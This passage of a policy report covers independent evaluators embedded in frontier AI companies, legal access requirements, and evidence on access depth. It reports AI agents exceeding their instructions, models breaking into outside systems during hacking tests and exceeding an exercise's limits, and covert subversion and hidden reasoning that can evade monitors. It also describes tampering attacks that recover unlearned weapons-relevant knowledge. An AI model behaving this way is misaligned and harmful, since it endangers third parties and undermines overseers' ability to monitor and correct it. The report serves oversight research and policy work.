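Other company heads soon responded. On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, of the developer xAI, also supported the idea. The AI Evaluator Forum cites similar calls from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. It cites none from Meta, although Meta and Google had both let METR use their internal models earlier in the year. A chief executive's public statement is a much weaker commitment than a signed agreement with an evaluator. Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further and announced who is coming in and what they may see.

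Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which, by Anthropic's description, companies promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. That promise is much looser than Amodei's. A company could arguably keep it by giving an outside firm an API key a week before launch, whereas "employee-like access" implies a desk, a laptop and colleagues to talk to.

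The Forum's open letter of 18 September tried to fix the terms before companies settled them alone. Its signatories, who include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, set five minimum conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent and control what they write. No frontier developer should own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find.
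2. Each company should take in several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. They should be able to speak freely to the company's board, and the company should redact only to protect a few critical interests, within a time limit.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators need funding that would survive a quarrel.
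5. Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. The exception is sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The fifth condition defines "employee-like" fairly precisely. Most employees at a large company can see only what their job requires, so evaluators promised ordinary staff access might see very little.

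### Access at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic began hosting evaluators in October, starting with six people from METR. They have company laptops, office space, and roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. As described, this arrangement comes close to meeting the letter's fifth condition.

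Anthropic had several reasons to act quickly. Сизов (2026) points out in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that a new case of AI agents exceeding their instructions had come to light every week or two since late August. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of over $2 trillion, and investors wanted to know that safety problems would not get in the way, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026).

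Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. The Accenture partnership involves the most money. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity for such work. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the partnership, which includes attacking models, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see and no settled way to fund them. A partnership on this scale could conflict with the letter's first condition, depending on what counts as "other" business.

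OpenAI followed on 16 November with a different design. Each of its four assessors has a defined job and receives what OpenAI agrees that job requires.

| Evaluator | Team and duration | What it can see | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; continuing, under Amodei's pledge | Internal tools and systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk assessment team does | Models, safety practices, incidents |
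| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, checkpoints and training data; records of interventions in training; monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Checkpoints, records of attempts and monitoring data from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed; then the strength of its monitors |
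| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; raw reasoning traces; selected tests and transcripts; safety case documents | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | A team of interpretability researchers | Model internals | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |

Apollo Research's assignment shows what this design can achieve. *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (Apollo Research, 2026) uses "subversion" to mean a model undermining the methods people use to align or control it or its successors. It lists four claims a developer must be able to make with confidence: training did not encourage subversion, strong tests find no tendency towards it, no model attempted it during internal use, and the developer would detect a model reasoning about it.

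A test just before release mainly checks the claim about tendencies. To check the claim about training, Apollo needs the training data and the records of how staff intervened. For the claim about internal use, it needs evidence of what models did inside the company, and for the claim about detection, it needs the models' raw reasoning and a close look at the monitors. The Apollo Research pilot covers all four claims, so although it concerns only one kind of risk, it examines stages of a model's development and use that outsiders have rarely seen.

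METR's first assessment at OpenAI is similarly deep but narrow. It covers a single training run, but METR sets its own priorities and can follow up on what it finds with new searches and experiments. This suits problems that nobody has defined in advance, as long as they lie in that run.

Transluce has the least time. Its team can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves each team member beforehand, checking for security problems, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-level access. The two organisations plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment and broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

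Access will not make up for weak methods at either company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, made this point about the METR team at Anthropic, saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI's pilot does not give assessors the access Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo can talk to staff on an approved list, but if anyone else approaches its team, it must bring in OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. None of the assessors can read Slack, where staff discuss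 their work.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use. Her statement may well be true, but it does not address the complaint about conversations and Slack.

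These restrictions could matter a lot in a case like Hugging Face. OpenAI has acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitors, which read models' reasoning for signs of trouble, did not run on the evaluations involved, so even a complete set of the monitors' alerts would have contained nothing about those evaluations. The early clues came from people. One team saw an agent on the message board, others discussed the suspicious activity in June, and one employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Somebody reading the company's internal messages might have come across one of these remarks by chance, but an assessor with a fixed list of documents and contacts would have had to know whom to ask.

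There is still a reasonable case for starting small. In July, two months before the pledges, Apollo wrote that developers hesitate to open their training runs to evaluators who lack proven methods, but evaluators cannot develop those methods without seeing training runs. It suggested beginning with a small part of the training data, or with an old run whose secrets had lost most of their value. OpenAI's November pilot is generous compared with that suggestion, because it has let METR examine the company's largest run to date.

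Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the pilot, because OpenAI chose to run it and the partners are credible, but should also say that it breaks Altman's pledge of 12 September. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord, which it plausibly does, and did not mention the pledge. He worries that OpenAI may be quietly replacing the pledge with the Accord's weaker promise.

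Both judgements seem right, and what happens in 2027 will show which matters more. The pilot will have been a first step if Transluce gets its broader assessment and the others move beyond their first assignments. If OpenAI instead repeats the arrangement with the same list of approved contacts, it will look like a retreat. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that even good access may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

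### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei's essay and Anthropic's October announcement both compare embedded evaluators to the officials regulators station inside large banks. A bank that takes reckless risks can harm people who have never dealt with it, so these officials try to spot the danger early. An official who is there all year can watch a problem develop and learn whom to ask about it. The comparison also suggests that a company can show outsiders its most valuable secrets and stay in business.

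The comparison with bank supervision favours Anthropic's arrangement over OpenAI's, because bank supervisors do not stop after six weeks. A Transluce employee who leaves in January will not see a training run that starts in March. Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating serious concerns.

The comparison is much weaker on power. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence and staff to act as a check, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. The point about authority is the hardest to answer. A bank supervisor works for the state and has legal powers, and the bank cannot replace her with someone it prefers. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and can advise the company to stop a training run but cannot order it to. Six people,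 however able, are also a small team for a company of Anthropic's size.

METR can publish its findings, which is an advantage over a bank supervisor, whose findings usually stay confidential. Anthropic has given up any right to veto METR's reports, though it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If Anthropic threw METR out after a critical report, customers, investors and politicians would soon hear of it. This gives METR some influence, particularly while Anthropic is trying to reassure investors. METR would have less influence if public interest in AI safety faded, or if a competitor were about to overtake Anthropic and the company thought a scandal was worth the risk.

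At OpenAI, the evaluator Transluce can take its concerns directly to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model. The committee is part of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, and Transluce will give it findings without redactions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally requested a delay twice. However, its members are part-time and may not have time to look into a warning properly, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff to oversee the company.

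An embedded evaluator can therefore learn much of what a bank supervisor would learn, but she has to persuade the company or its board to act on it. Some critics of the Anthropic arrangement want stronger government regulation for this reason, and some legislators have proposed putting government evaluators inside the companies.

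## The case for access required by law

Supporters of a legal right of access think a developer's power to withdraw access weakens evaluators, even if no developer ever uses it. An evaluator who hopes to return next year has a reason to soften this year's report, and a company that dislikes a line of inquiry can leave it out of the next contract. On this view, evaluators who depend on a developer's permission may help it find its own mistakes but cannot hold it to account.

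Voluntary access also covers only the companies that agree to it, which may be the ones with the least to hide. In September, Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard, but thought it would take legislation to make every company accept them (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Outside testing takes staff time and may delay a launch, so a developer that allows it can fall behind a competitor that doesn't, whereas a law would put the same burden on both.

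Three days later, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to the Senate. They welcomed the companies' recent promises of transparency but complained that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They wanted audits to be mandatory and independent.

The White House Accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). On 3 December, the administration's AI task force and company leaders set an end-of-month deadline for hiring external safety auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, names the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. A company that hires no auditors by 31 December will have broken its promise but will not have broken the law.

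### The European Union's code of practice

The European Union has come closest to requiring outside evaluation. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning very large-scale harms. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply and lists four systemic risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

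The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared and the Commission has confirmed as adequate. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the EU AI Act, but can show its compliance in other ways. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

Signatories must have qualified, independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the terms. The evaluators need academic or professional technical expertise and must follow strict rules on security and confidentiality. The developer must give them adequate access, which may include activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Most evaluations should last at least 20 business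 days.

A developer may go without outside evaluators if its model is comparably safe to another that has already proved safe, or if it has made reasonable efforts to find qualified evaluators and failed. The first exemption spares small updates from a full round of testing, but the developer is best placed to make the comparison and has an interest in making it generously. Under the second, the shortage of evaluators loosens the requirement. A company might also fail to find suitable evaluators because it offers poor terms, so the Commission would need to look at what the company offered as well as how hard it searched.

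During drafting, some in industry wanted the code to encourage outside assessment only where a developer lacked the expertise to do it, and to drop the emphasis on grey-box and white-box access. Supporters replied that no company has every kind of expertise it needs. The Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* adds that assessment must be independent for people to trust the results.

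The drafters kept the requirement but left much of its content open. Access has to be "appropriate", which can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues match best practice to the first of their access levels, AL1 (black-box), the state of the art to AL2 (grey-box) and more innovative methods to AL3 (white-box). They expect the standards to shift, so a method that counts as innovative today could later become ordinary practice.

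This reading may be too generous to developers. Under Charnock and colleagues' scheme, a developer could meet the lowest standard without showing evaluators any model internals, yet the code's own examples of adequate access include activations and gradients, which the scheme places in AL3. These are only examples, however, and the code does not specify when an evaluator needs each of them. A company and a regulator could easily disagree about a particular model, and no public ruling has settled the point.

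The release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that the code had little effect before anyone could enforce it. Anthropic said in July 2025 that it would sign the code, and it released the model that September, after the AI Act's rules for such models had taken effect. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo Research still had less than a week with the model. This was far short of the 20-day norm, but not necessarily a breach, since the norm applies only to "most" evaluations.

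The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that from 2 August 2026 the Commission can enforce the Act by requesting information, demanding access to models and ordering recalls. Under the Act, it may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and may request access through an API or to the source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By early December, no demand for access under these powers was publicly known.

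The Commission's powers under the Act matter more than the code in a serious dispute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that a signatory may withdraw its signature at any time, so a developer could in principle leave the code rather than accept an evaluator it disliked. To avoid the Act, it would have to give up the European market. However, the Act gives the right of access to the Commission and the experts it appoints, so a university or nonprofit that the Commission has not chosen gains no right it could enforce itself.

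### Three bills in Congress

The United States has no federal law of this kind, but by early December 2026 members of Congress had written three serious proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations, and each would let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would leave the testing to independent verification organisations, which belong to neither the developer nor the government.

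| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, as revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Main condition | Models must meet government safety standards | The government must approve a model before release | No binding federal safety standards |
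| Support | Both parties | Democratic | Democratic |

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest on access. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before it released them, so they would be present during the period that most worries Apollo Research. CAISI, the government's existing testing body, could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight. Evaluators would need to follow a model through training to check compliance with the limit on capability gains.

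In her office's press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Sara Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. The bill it outlines would impose civil penalties for violations, but it is only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. The Commerce Secretary would gain emergency powers to halt a model almost at once.

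MONITOR would set up a licensing system, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Under FRONTIER, the outside verifier would matter more because there would be no federal standard. The version that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan introduced in July divided developers by size. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, an outside body, which would not need a full licence, would certify that a large developer was following a safety framework of its choice. Only very large developers would need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safety practices were adequate.

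Checking whether a developer's framework is adequate is much more demanding than checking whether the developer followed it, because a developer could follow a weak framework perfectly. It would also require more access. An auditor can often confirm from documents that a company ran the tests it promised, but she would need to study the model and the tests to judge whether the tests were good enough.

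The July bill aimed to replace differing state rules with uniform national ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An earlier draft would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. All three December proposals leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, and his absence as a sponsor may make it harder to pass.

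Anthropic has circulated a draft AI safety bill in Congress, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have 72 hours from completing the assessment to report it. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control.

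Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill gives the government much weaker powers to respond to a bad result than FRONTIER does, and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The draft would still require regular outside evaluations under federal law, whereas access now depends on a developer's invitation. But if an evaluator found a serious danger that was not imminent, there might be nobody with the power to act on it.

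### State laws in California and New York

State laws are already in force or on their way, but their requirements for outside assessment are much weaker. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that none were involved.

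*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the thinking behind California's SB 53. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. The disclosures should then show lawmakers what stricter rules ought to cover. Singer and colleagues regard the law as a first step and think California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

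New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach, relying mainly on disclosure, and Illinois has followed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that state measures are largely alike in requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. This helps outsiders indirectly by giving them published commitments to check, but it does not give them the access they need to check them.

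PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported on 8 December that California lawmakers want independent auditors stationed inside the companies that build the most advanced models. If their bill passes, the state would require companies to involve outsiders, rather than only asking whether they had.

### What an auditor would have to see

A law that requires an "independent audit" can achieve little if it does not specify how thorough the audit must be. Brundage and colleagues address this with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence other people can have in an auditor's conclusions about a company. The access levels of Charnock and colleagues instead describe what an evaluator can do with a model.

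| Level | What the conclusions rest on | What they cover | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best of current practice; a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
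| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted | The full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to rule out significant deception by the company | The full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |

An auditor's access would depend on the level and scope of the audit. It could cover model internals, training processes, governance records, staff interviews and how the company allocates its computing power. At AAL-1, the auditor might test one model and accept the company's description of how staff use it. At AAL-2, the auditor would want to check that description, perhaps by reading internal records and interviewing the people who approved the model's use.

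Computing records show why the higher levels are so hard. Suppose a company's chips could have done 100 units of work in three months. Its records assign 45 units to customers, 30 to training runs the auditor knows about and 10 to research. The other 15 units might have gone unused, or the company might have used them to train a model it hasn't mentioned. To find out, the auditor needs records of what the chips did. An AAL-4 auditor must also be able to allow for the possibility that the company is deceiving her, so she needs some way to tell whether it altered those records too.

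Brundage and colleagues propose audits that extend well beyond the model, covering misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding held, and the finding would lapse when those conditions changed. Periodic deep reviews, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and automated monitoring would keep the findings current.

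They want private auditors to do this work, partly because they doubt that governments alone have the expertise or speed it requires. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees financial auditors, would set standards for the government to approve and could strike off auditors who fell short. Government buyers could refuse to buy AI from unaudited companies, and insurers might make similar demands. A developer could still refuse an audit, but it would lose customers or insurance cover. This arrangement falls between voluntary access and a legal duty, and it could start sooner than most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions.

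### Objections to a legal requirement

There may not be enough qualified evaluators for a law to work. Suppose ten developers each release six models a year, and each model needs four outside teams, one for each of the EU's four risks, for 20 business days. This comes to

10 × 6 × 4 × 20 = 4,800 team-days.

A team that works 220 days a year could complete 11 of these evaluations, so meeting the law's requirements would take about 22 teams, and they would have no time left to develop new tests. The inputs are guesses, but existing capacity is small. AISI assessed 30 models in its first two years, and METR sent six people to Anthropic. If lawmakers required audits before there were enough competent auditors, weak firms would do the work, and audits could become the checkbox exercise that Brundage and colleagues fear.

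Governments might be able to do the work themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that with only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. With five developers, the total calculated above falls to about 11 teams, a manageable size for a government agency. But the agency would have to recruit and retain people whom AI companies can pay far more.

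Lawmakers also risk fixing standards before the science is settled. Singer and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early can entrench rules that don't work, while waiting can leave society exposed. A statute that named particular benchmarks in 2024 would already look dated, and one that demanded AAL-4 today would be impossible to meet. A law can avoid much of this problem by guaranteeing access and leaving the methods to evaluators. The EU code does roughly that, but its wording is vague as a result. The word "appropriate" will still make sense in five years, but a company can also interpret it now as requiring very little.

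Developers also worry about delay. Twenty business days is four weeks, which is a long time when a rival might release a better model next month. The actual delay would usually be shorter, because outside evaluators can work while the company runs its own final tests. If those tests take three weeks, the outside evaluation adds one week. Charnock and colleagues accept that longer evaluations could still disrupt release schedules and would take up staff time.

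A law can set a deadline to limit how long testing delays a release, but the deadline weakens the test. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal for mandatory evaluation by CAISI before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI failed to finish in time. An understaffed agency would often miss deadlines, so the requirement would slow careful companies without stopping a reckless one. Letting the agency extend the deadline for a stated reason would help, though developers would want a limit on how often it could do this.

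Finally, government access creates security risks. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work with several companies may carry what they have learned from one to another. Government evaluators would visit every leading developer, so their files might contain more sensitive information than any one company's. Hackers could steal those files. In 2015, the United States disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel office. Governments may also want to use what their inspectors find, such as a model's ability to break into foreign networks.

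The SAFE AI Act would reduce the risk of theft by having evaluators work at the companies, where most of the sensitive material could stay. It would do less to stop officials from exploiting a discovery, because they could remember it after they left. But governments already have some of this knowledge, because AISI and CAISI test models without safeguards under voluntary agreements. A law could at least set out who may see it and what they may use it for.

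## Whether deeper access and more time produce better findings

Most arguments for deeper access assume that evaluators who can see more will find more. Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the best-known case for this in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). At the time, as far as the public knew, outside testers of leading closed models could do little more than prompt the models, read the replies and consult some basic documents.

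Casper and colleagues' main complaint about testing a model only through queries is that nobody can try every possible input, so an evaluator has to guess which ones matter. A standard set of questions can easily miss a jailbreak or a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. A developer who knows the questions can also correct the model's answers without fixing the underlying fault. Queries alone don't let an evaluator study the model separately from its filters, and explanations based only on inputs and outputs are often unreliable.

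Some of these points have held up better than others. Developers can let evaluators test a model with its filters switched off without giving them access to its internals. Experiments now provide good support for the claim that changing a model's internals reveals more than prompting does. Casper and colleagues also expected interpretability tools to give stronger assurance about what a model knows and can do, but that remains much less certain.

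### Attacks on a model's internals

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared the two approaches directly. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, and applied eight methods of unlearning. Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case biology that could also help someone make a weapon. They saved eight checkpoints for each method and added one model that other researchers had published, for a total of 65.

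They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks. Five changed only the input, for example by searching for a string of characters that would draw out the answers. The other six were "tampering" attacks, which disturbed the activations, deleted some weights or fine-tuned the model. The scores below are for each unlearning method's best checkpoint on a multiple-choice biology benchmark, where guessing would earn about 25%.

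| Model | Before any attack | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, nothing removed | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| Average of all eight unlearning methods | 28% | 32% | 61% |

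Most of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove was still in the models, and fine-tuning could bring it back within 16 training steps. An evaluator who could only send prompts would have missed this and concluded that unlearning had mostly worked. Scores returned roughly to their original level and stopped there, which suggests that the models were recovering old knowledge rather than learning from the biology papers used for fine-tuning. Tamper Attack Resistance withstood fine-tuning best, but the model it produced could barely write fluent text.

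On the original model, the best input attack did slightly better than tampering. Tampering helped when training had suppressed something, so an evaluator who already has a good helpful-only version may gain less from fine-tuning than these averages suggest.

The fine-tuning attacks were especially effective, and a developer can offer fine-tuning through an API without revealing the model's activations or gradients. The experiment is therefore better evidence for letting evaluators fine-tune a model than for giving them full access to its activations and gradients.

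Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering could warn of jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet, using their five input attacks as stand-ins. Models that were vulnerable to fine-tuning also tended to be vulnerable to the input attacks, and fine-tuning usually recovered more capability, so it could serve as a cautious estimate of what a future jailbreak might achieve. This depends on future jailbreaks resembling the five input attacks.

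Frontier models are far larger than the one in this experiment, and their safeguards include separate filters. Still, Che and colleagues cite a 2023 case in which researchers jailbroke a closed model, GPT-3.5, by fine-tuning it on as few as ten examples. Fine-tuning can also damage a model, and an evaluator might mistake a damaged model for a safe one. *TamperBench* (2026), a later test suite for these attacks, therefore measures general ability as well as harmful answers.

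In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the objective was. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only query the model did not. One unsuccessful team is a tiny sample, and because it lacked both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show which mattered more. Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison on a frontier model from 2026.

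### How many runs it takes to find a rare fault

More time and higher usage limits also help, even if the evaluator never sees inside the model. If a fault appears with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For a fault that appears once in 10,000 runs, 1,000 runs give a 9.5% chance. To reach 95%, the evaluator needs

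n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

or about 30,000 runs. The same rule works in reverse. An evaluator who sees no fault in 1,000 runs can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a product with a million uses a day could still go wrong 3,000 times a day.

If each run is an agent task lasting an hour and the developer lets the evaluator run 20 at once, she can complete 480 runs a day, provided they continue through nights and weekends. In one week, she could complete 3,360 runs and would have a 29% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in one in 10,000 runs. In four weeks, or about the 20 business days in the European code, she could complete 13,440 runs and would have a 74% chance. She would need almost nine weeks to reach 95%.

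If the developer raised the limit to 100 runs at once, she would have an 81% chance in one week, higher than in four weeks at the old limit. A developer that cannot delay a launch could therefore make up for some of the lost time by allowing more use. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A generous usage limit would have helped them collect samples in that time, but it would not have given their staff more hours to design tests, repair faulty ones or read the results. Charnock and colleagues count those extra hours among the main benefits of a longer window.

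Evaluators can find common faults without a long period of access or many runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of AISI's hacking exercise in nine of 43 runs. At that rate, ten runs would have had a 90% chance of including at least one such case. AISI found this behaviour without looking inside the model.

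An evaluator may learn more about very rare faults from past runs than from new ones. A developer's logs can cover training, testing and internal use on a scale that no outsider could reproduce. If a fault appeared in one of every 10,000 records, a set of 481 million records would contain about 48,000 examples.

Anthropic searched its transcripts after its models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, staff discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This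 search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

METR's involvement was useful here before its staff had analysed anything, because preparing the records for an outsider exposed a gap in the company's own search. But even a very large search finds only what it is designed to detect. The first scan looked for things like web addresses, so it could easily have missed a model that deceived its user without going online.

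### What METR found with different kinds of access

METR's access has varied a lot between assessments. When it evaluated GPT-5 in summer 2025, it could read the model's reasoning traces. It also gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions meant to confirm the assumptions behind its assessment. The answers affect how far evaluators can rely on the traces, since training can remove signs of a problem from a model's reasoning without fixing the problem itself.

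METR had less to work with when it tested Claude Mythos 5 before release in June 2026. It used an API and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic (METR, 2026). The model solved some of METR's 38 hardest software tasks that no public model it had tested could solve. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's ability because it had too few tasks that were hard enough. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. With more time, METR might have built harder tasks, which access to the model's activations would not have provided.

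METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. The first review, from October 2025, concerned sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning harmful actions that the models might take on their own. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the full report, an internal critique of it and sample data from its alignment tests, answered questions in writing, and let METR interview key employees. Among other things, METR asked about a "deceptive AI persona" that staff had seen in early snapshots of the model. An evaluator with access only to the finished model would probably not have known to ask about it.

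METR agreed that the risk was low, but its main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought that simple reasoning, such as noticing a test or keeping a bad goal in mind, might never need to appear in the reasoning trace, so Anthropic could be overconfident about its monitoring. This concern slightly reduced METR's confidence but did not change its conclusion. The review also led Anthropic to improve its report. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor ones.

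Early in 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic again shared an unredacted report and other internal material (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment, and noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

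The disagreement was sharper in May 2026, when METR examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also said that AI could substantially speed up AI research, and so add to the risk, before it could do all of that research itself.

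METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. METR's access to unpublished material was more useful for judging Anthropic's argument than for determining how dangerous the model was.

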